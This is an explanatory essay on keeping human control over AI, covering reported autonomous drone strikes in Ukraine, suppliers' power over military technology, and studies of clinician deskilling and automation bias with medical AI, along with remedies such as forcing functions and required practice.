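By late 2026, two attacks in Ukraine stood out as reported cases of drones killing people after selecting targets without a human. The evidence for the first is thin. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event in June 2026. By his account, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine around mid-2024, cut their communications and switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they attacked any target in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

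Piloted drones later inspected the area and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The conclusion that the autonomous drones killed them is therefore an inference from the bodies found there. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only partly autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

Gerald Mako, who studies military AI at Cambridge, notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons. He adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This prohibition seems to conflict with the self-guiding drones Ukrainian troops already use, unless it applies only to the choice of target.

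There is more evidence about the second attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation that The New York Times published in August. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Such drones contained small Nvidia computers holding images of the terrain, and code that showed what kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

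According to the specialists' reconstruction, operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and find the propane tanks by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there instead. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. All the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, although reporters saw and photographed two other drones with the same computer, and Nvidia confirmed what the computer was.

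The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been a failure to avoid a building, not a wrong choice of target. People had also chosen to send explosives to a petrol station in an inhabited city. A pilot with the same orders would have endangered mostly the same people, but might have seen them and turned away.

These attacks were still exceptional. Meduza says that both armies used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported in November that autonomous weapons were not yet widely used. But the technology is spreading. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war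 against Ukraine*. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country has been testing systems that choose targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

### Satellite links, chips and guidance software

Even a skilled pilot can lose a drone if a company does not provide the connection. Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022, including drone video and commands to some drone boats. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack by drone boats on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage there, but later corrected this because there had been none.

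Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink service in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region. According to its sources, at least 100 terminals lost their connection, surveillance drones lost contact and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Three years later SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian government to block unregistered terminals, including ones that Russia had mounted on attack drones.

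Ukrainian operators kept their skill, equipment and formal command throughout, while SpaceX decided where they could exercise that command. The refusal over Crimea was a fixed limit that planners could work around, but the reported shutdown in Kherson removed control that a plan already relied on. SpaceX had much of this power because Ukraine had no comparable network.

An autonomous drone avoids this dependence because it needs no link that the satellite company could cut. However, to escape the company's power over the drone, the commander gives up control during the flight, and still relies on suppliers for parts and software.

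Russia's autonomous drones depend on the Jetson Orin, a computer module made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely for a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider, Nvidia told the New York Times that it could not track every device. The company therefore has almost no control over how Russia uses the modules. Governments have more influence over future deliveries than Nvidia has over modules already sold, but Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons still arrive through China.

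China also supplies Ukraine, but less reliably. CSIS reports that China banned sales of key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine, which helped push Ukrainian firms to develop their own. These firms build guidance software partly from open-source code and train small models that run on cheap chips, so no foreign company can switch them off in flight. Foreign firms also supply guidance technology. In 2025, the US-based company Auterion agreed to deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract.

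Like other offline software, these kits keep working without their supplier. But they become outdated quickly because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so the recognition models need fresh battlefield data.

### Control before launch

Defenders of autonomous drones can reply that a commander controls the weapon by choosing where it goes, when, and what it may attack. Armies have long controlled artillery this way, since nobody can call back a shell. France rules out fully autonomous weapons but allows partly autonomous ones, relying on what a French admiral quoted by AFP calls "appropriate control" by a commander. The reply is sound if the commander's judgement still holds when the drone strikes, which is harder to ensure with a drone that searches for its target than with a shell that lands where it was aimed.

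Even if a commander has just confirmed that an area contains only enemy vehicles, other people could enter while the drone is searching. At a walking speed of about 5 km an hour, someone 250 metres away could reach the area during a three-minute search, and someone nearly 1.7 km away could reach it during a 20-minute search. Both armies also use what Sass calls "sleeping drones", which wait on the ground for hours until a target appears. If such a drone chose its own target after four hours, the commander would have had to know about everyone within 20 km, and much farther if they had cars. Choosing an area therefore gives the commander real control only if the drone also has a short time limit or a physical barrier keeps other people out.

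The type of target matters as much, and soldiers are the hardest case because they may surrender after the launch and software may confuse the two sides. A Ukrainian maker of machine guns that track people automatically told the BBC that it had left out automatic firing because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform. Sass describes an attack in which Ukrainian drones and ground robots made Russian troops surrender with no Ukrainian soldiers taking part in the assault. He calls the operation fully autonomous. A surrender is only safe, however, if someone or something on the other side can recognise it and stop the attack, and "Terminator mode", as Kokhanovskyy described it, had no way to do this.

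By these standards the Chasiv Yar test looks poorly controlled, even if its planners knew the area well, because they set almost no limit on what the drones could attack there. The operators in the Zaporizhzhia attack chose a precise place and a narrow type of target, but civilians were likely to be there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, takes the deaths as evidence that such control is an illusion. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) he asks who intended them, when the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He is right that courts may struggle to prove intent, but the better criticism of the operators is that they used their control badly, since they could foresee that an explosion at a petrol station could kill somebody, even without knowing who it would be.

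Commanders also need to know how the drone will behave, including what it will do if it meets an obstacle or finds no target. They can learn this only from tests in similar conditions. They also need an independent check on the software that marks areas as clear and on the manufacturer's error rates for the drone.

The people who choose an area for an autonomous drone will not learn from experience the way a pilot does, by seeing on the screen what the drone is about to hit. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator log. After the Chasiv Yar test, someone had to send piloted drones to find out what had happened. Unless commanders do this routinely, or the drones carry recorders that survive, the person who chooses the next area will not know whether the last choice was a mistake.

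## Medical AI and the skills of clinicians

Researchers have used hospital records to measure how well doctors work without AI after they have become used to it. Hospitals keep better records than drone operators, who may never learn whether a drone they sent to search an area hit the right target.

In medicine, human control over an AI tool means that a clinician can spot a wrong output, override it and answer for the result. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol, who reported those claims, advises clinicians to be able to justify following or rejecting a recommendation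 with a reason other than that the system produced it. They can do that only if they can still judge the case themselves.

Some medical AI systems make decisions without a clinician. In 2018 the US regulator, the FDA, cleared a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without a specialist reading the images. In its main trial, with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and gave a correct negative result for 90.7% of those who did not. Staff at an ordinary clinic usually cannot read a retinal photograph, so they have no such skill to lose, but they also cannot spot a wrong answer. Control rests with the people who tested the system, chose which patients it may examine and set the rules for referral, much as commanders set a weapon's limits before launch.

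An AI that assists a clinician is different, because the hospital relies on the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes, and the clinician's skill can fade.

### A fall in detection in Poland

The colonoscopy finding that Gan and Gan cite in support of their model comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and, while withdrawing it, checks the lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each 1% increase in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination.

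*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but used it only on certain dates, so the researchers could examine colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

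The main doubt is whether the patients in the two periods were comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the records do not show. The doctors were also busier, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

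On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate on days both with and without AI. The doctors may also have become less watchful on all days, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

If the doctors did get worse, a change in attention seems a more likely cause than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time to lose one built up over decades. The pilots in Casner's study still flew well by hand after years of automation. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. A doctor who has begun to wait for the AI's box may need only a reminder, or a few days without the AI, to recover.

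Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) gave a more favourable reading in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors with a reliable aid might put less effort into constant vigilance and more into exposing more of the lining or judging which growths matter, which they call "skill reallocation". The Polish figures give little sign of such a benefit. The detection rate with AI did not exceed the rate before AI was introduced, and in colonoscopies without AI, the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. The steady number of advanced adenomas also suggests that any extra adenomas the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating".

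### No clear fall in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They found no significant difference between the first phase and the last. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which differ in almost every other respect:

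| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies behind them |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 over three phases |
| Exposure to AI | About three months | 69 to 312 colonoscopies each |
| Test of unaided work | On days without AI, while it was in use on others | After the AI had gone |
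| What counted | An adenoma or cancer, identified in the laboratory | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by the doctor |
| Patients | None with inflammatory bowel disease | 13% with inflammatory bowel disease |
| Unaided rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Others: 31.9% and 36.3% |

Timing alone could explain the different results. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI. In Norway, the average colonoscopy in the third phase took place about four months after the average one with AI for the experienced doctors, and about six months after for the others. A doctor who had got used to waiting for the box had time to lose the habit. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after the AI is removed.

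The outcome measure could also explain the difference. A doctor who stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would score lower in Poland but the same in Norway, where only polyps of 5 mm or more counted.

The Norwegian study is also compatible with a sizeable fall in detection. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a detection rate of 28.3% means odds of 0.283/0.717, or about 0.395. Multiplying by the lower limit of 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, which is a rate of 0.300/1.300, or 23.1%, a fall of about five percentage points. The same calculation for the less experienced doctors gives a similar possible fall, from 31.9% to 27.0%.

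The six-point fall in Poland lies just outside this range. But the Polish estimate is uncertain too, and a true loss of three or four points would fit both studies. Pedersen and colleagues can fairly report "no significant deskilling" in Norway, but they have not ruled deskilling out.

The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the less experienced doctors came almost entirely from a change in who performed the colonoscopies, rather than from learning. Three of the seven doctors, all with lower rates, performed only 56 between them in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this change alone would have raised the group's figure to 35.8%. The later patients were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences made polyps more likely, and the published comparison appears not to allow for them. Less experienced doctors also tend to improve with practice.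 These changes could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Longer exposure and doctors who learn with AI

A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish conditions and lasted much longer. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors kept working both with and without it. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it, matched for the patients' characteristics. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% neither improved nor declined in those rooms.

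This is the best evidence that regular use of AI need not weaken unaided detection. However, it comes from one hospital, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors also improve over three years for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. A small harmful effect of AI could therefore have slowed the doctors' progress without making them worse than when they started.

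None of these studies included complete beginners, who would be most at risk of never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the comparison covered the next 1,000 that each performed, all without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile polyps (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss, and spent about a minute longer on the inspection.

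The researchers think these doctors learned to look more carefully because they saw frequent alerts during training. This is plausible, because a box on the screen shows a trainee what a subtle polyp looks like at the moment it appears. But nobody assigned the six doctors to their groups at random, and doctors' detection rates vary widely. In the first phase of the Norwegian study, one experienced doctor found polyps in 12% of patients and another in 37%. With three doctors in each group, a five-point gap could easily reflect differences between the individual doctors, however many patients they examined.

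In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but the improvement did not last once the AI was removed. They had learned little from it that they could use alone. Shen and Tamkin's programmers and the students in other experiments had similar results with chatbots. Trainees may still learn more from a box drawn on a video than from a finished answer, since they have to look at the spot and decide what it is.

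### Wrong advice in the clinic

A doctor can keep every skill and still fail to use it when a machine gives wrong advice. Sánchez describes the best-known experiment on this, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

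| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice. The gap overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions also raised the scores in the first column. A tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not reach a clinic, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in real screening.

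A missing warning can do as much harm as a wrong one. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers made errors of omission like those of Skitka's students, but they were professionals doing their own job. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

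People may also follow bad advice from any source that seems expert. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether it was labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert. In Klingbeil's game, by contrast, only the AI label had an effect. Doctors are used to deferring to specialists, which may explain why the label mattered less to them.

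Advice from language models is harder to check than a box on a scan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a model if they wished. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal advice. The course evidently did not make them immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped, since the study had no untrained group for comparison.

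Wrong AI advice does not always cancel the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely and incorrect support made people less accurate than they were alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. The doctors who benefit most from advice thus seem least able to tell when it is bad.

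Evidence from real care is more reassuring, though limited. A randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. Researchers who tried to identify the chatbot consultations from the doctors' notes did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between consultations with and without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence of how doctors would handle a wrong assessment, because the notes would also look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot's advice or would have reached the same conclusions without it.

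Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, though Goh and colleagues suggest that some wrote poor prompts and others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. On these cases, human control led to worse diagnoses than letting the model answer alone would have. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the gap may now be larger, unless doctors have also become better at using them.

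### A model that failed unnoticed and a tool that a hospital dropped

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Independent researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also raised an alert for 17% of patients without sepsis.

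These rates imply about 66 cases of sepsis in every 1,000 stays. The model would raise about 180 alerts, of which 22 would be correct, and miss the other 44 cases. A doctor who receives a false alert can examine the patient and dismiss the alert. But missed cases produce no alert, and a doctor who treats one patient at a time cannot see that the model misses two thirds of cases. Clinicians with perfect unaided skill might have caught many of these patients and still not have discovered that the model was poor. Discovering that required someone to count the results for the whole hospital, so control over a clinical tool also depends on people who do not treat the patients.

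Stanford's outpatient endoscopy unit tried an AI detection device for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without it, according to Zhou, who works there. The difference was not significant, so the unit stopped using the device, although the staff are still discussing whether to adopt one. Zhou says that she instead rinses the lining, fits a cuff to the instrument to help expose hidden areas, and examines the right side of the bowel a second time. The unit also monitors each doctor's detection rates and inspection times, and helps those who find fewer adenomas to improve.

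Stanford could easily give up the device because its doctors had used it for only three months and did at least as well without it. If the unit had used the device for ten years and many of its doctors had trained on it, performance might drop sharply on the first day without it. The device would then look indispensable, even if the doctors had once done just as well alone. Comparing performance with and without a tool shows how much people need it now, which can be more than it originally helped them.

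### The case for accepting dependence

If assisted care is better and the tool rarely fails, insisting that clinicians keep their unaided skill can harm patients. The best evidence that assisted care is better comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which readers may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). If a country refused AI to keep its radiologists in practice, they would find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened. Some of those cancers might never cause harm, but others would go untreated for longer.

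The largest study in colonoscopy comes from the VA, the American health service for veterans. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the VA placed AI devices in 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. Doctors with high and low initial detection rates improved by similar amounts.

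Combining the VA's figures with the Polish ones gives a sense of how much deskilling would matter. Suppose that AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas from 50.7% to 54.9% when it is on, but deskilling lowers that share by six points, to 44.7%, when it is off. Doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall with AI unless it was off for more than 41% of colonoscopies (4.2 divided by 10.2).

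Switching the AI off for practice also means missing some adenomas. The VA performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Suppose that it switched the AI off for a tenth of them, and that this kept everyone's skill at the old level. In those 24,000 procedures, doctors would find adenomas in about 1,000 fewer patients than with AI. If outages affected 1% of all procedures, or 2,400, doctors would find adenomas in 144 more patients during the outages because they had kept their skill. The practice would harm about seven times as many patients as it helped. It would help more patients than it harmed only if the AI was down more than 7% of the time.

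These numbers strongly support van de Sande and colleagues' view that losing one skill can be an acceptable part of redesigning care. The researchers add the condition that hospitals must preserve whatever people still need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Jason Dominitz, who led the VA study, compares the devices to reversing cameras. Drivers used to a camera may have more accidents without one, but the camera may prevent more accidents than this dependence causes.

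The argument is strongest when care can wait, one of the situations where Gan and Gan see little need for a human reserve. For example, a patient whose colonoscopy falls on the day of an outage can often come back the following week.

### What a reply needs to show

The calculation above counts the value of unaided skill only when the AI is off, but doctors also use that skill while it is on, to find the polyps it misses and dismiss its false alarms. The VA measured the 54.9% soon after the devices arrived, among doctors who had learned to work without them. If those doctors' own skill fades, or new doctors never acquire it, the assisted rate could fall too. A fall of 4.2 points would remove the whole gain, even if the AI were always available. A convincing reply to the calculation would need to show that assisted results get worse as unaided skill declines. The Polish rate of 25.3% with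 AI, below the original 28.4% without it, fits such a decline, but the change in patients could have produced the same figure.

It would also need to show that failures are more common, longer or harder to notice than the calculation assumes. Outages are the easiest failures to deal with, because everyone knows about them. The sepsis model kept running as usual while it missed most cases. One per cent may be a fair guess for outages, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for failures like the sepsis model's.

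A third reply is that assisted care may not be better in the ways that matter to patients. This objection is serious in colonoscopy, where the additional adenomas that AI finds are mostly tiny and unlikely to become cancer. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, discuss two randomised trials in people whose stool tests had found blood. AI did not increase the detection of advanced growths in either trial. The European endoscopy society recommends AI only weakly, partly because removing and monitoring more small polyps takes resources. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths with AI.

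Other evidence on cancer is mixed. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network reports that among American patients, the rate of cancer between six months and three years after a colonoscopy was 0.21% before AI came into use and 0.11% afterwards. Other improvements over the same years could have contributed. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that in Okumura's study, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so such a large difference may mean that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI.

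If small adenomas matter little, patients lose less when doctors practise without AI, but they also lose less from the decline that Budzyń and colleagues measured, because detection of advanced adenomas did not change. Doubts about the value of AI in colonoscopy therefore weaken the case for accepting dependence on it without making deskilling more harmful. The benefit of AI is better established in breast screening, but there is almost no evidence that readers lose their unaided skill.

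A decisive study would follow doctors for years and compare their results, with and without AI, with those of similar doctors who never had it. The VA could have continued such a comparison between its facilities, but because the devices did well, it decided to buy them for all of its roughly 155 endoscopy units.

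## Ways to preserve control and how well they work

The VA has decided to buy AI for all its endoscopy units, so it has to keep doctors attentive while the AI works and skilled enough to work without it when it fails. Researchers have tested remedies for inattention much more thoroughly than remedies for lost skill or for a supplier's power, because they can produce inattention in a laboratory within an hour.

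### Deciding before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that makes people think before they accept a machine's advice. One version hides the advice until the user has recorded a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this version and two others, one that made people wait 30 seconds for the advice and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. For comparison, some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately.

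| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not significantly improve their overall results. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the overall result by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The averages therefore imply that people rejected more good advice, choosing correctly in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, down from 72%. Deciding first worked no better than the other two designs.

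People found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to catch the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, whose rate of following wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. For everyone else the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's ratings of 200 mammograms by one category. Six radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's rating first. When they rated first, they still changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of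 cases.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower question in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants used an AI writing assistant that proposed a plan before producing a draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Users preferred being asked what would happen if one step changed, but this worked less well. Asking both questions was no better than asking one and may have been worse.

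Explanations of the AI's advice are less dependable. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out unaided. In a trial with 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations marked on the images did not significantly reduce the harm. The six radiologists made fewer errors with such explanations, but AuntMinnieEurope lists the round with explanations as the last of three using the same mammograms, so familiarity may have helped.

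Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought before the aid influenced them, though these experiments did not measure this use. A second reviewer needs that record to look for the aid's errors among the cases where the person and the aid disagreed.

The main drawback is that a person who fully works out each case before seeing the advice saves little time by using the aid. A hospital could save time by hiding the advice in only a random tenth of cases. It would catch fewer errors, but it would learn how well its staff work alone and how often they disagree with the machine.

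### Accountability and warnings

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* found something similar with 52 students who had to identify friends and enemies in a simulation. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

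Accountability did not work as well on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Airline pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter can probably add little to their sense of responsibility.

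Employers can also hold people accountable for the wrong thing. An officer who must explain every delay but not every wrong approval has a reason to approve quickly. And if the officer has only 20 seconds per case, holding them accountable for accuracy mostly determines who is blamed for errors.

Telling people to check automated advice has not worked well. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, one group was told that they must verify the aid's instructions, and half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither measure had a significant effect. Only a briefing on automation bias helped, and only when the advice was wrong. Students who received the briefing followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who received ordinary training. The notices on AI chatbots that tell users to check important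 information closely resemble the "Verify" prompt.

The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used an invented disease and tissue samples, suggest that warnings can keep people from adopting an AI's bias. Warnings that specify which errors to expect may work better than general ones because they are easier to act on.

### Letting people see the machine fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared being told that an aid can fail with experiencing its failures. They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, in which an aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter made sure they knew it.

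In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned about failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

The lesson was narrow, however. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who acted on it had opened all the readings that could have proved it wrong. An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include each kind of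 failure that matters, but its designers can include only failures they know about.

The study was small. It tested participants on the same day as their training, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. The model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* implies that the effect will fade as the machine keeps working.

### Required practice

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power try to preserve skill by requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties.

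These rules ensure that people have worked recently, but the work may not have exercised the skills they need in an emergency. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested were making landings at about three times the American minimum rate, yet seven of the 27 flew outside the limits allowed in a licensing test. Extra landings would also do little for the navigation skills that had faded in Casner's pilots. A reactor operator may spend most of a shift watching the plant run itself, and Bainbridge thought this kind of work eroded skill.

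The nuclear rules also require an annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. This better addresses the concern about dependence, because operators rehearse situations where they would have to take over. Using a simulator also avoids the harm of practising on the public. In the VA example, that harm outweighed the benefit. According to Gan and Gan, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Whether it can replace the variety of routine work depends on the task.

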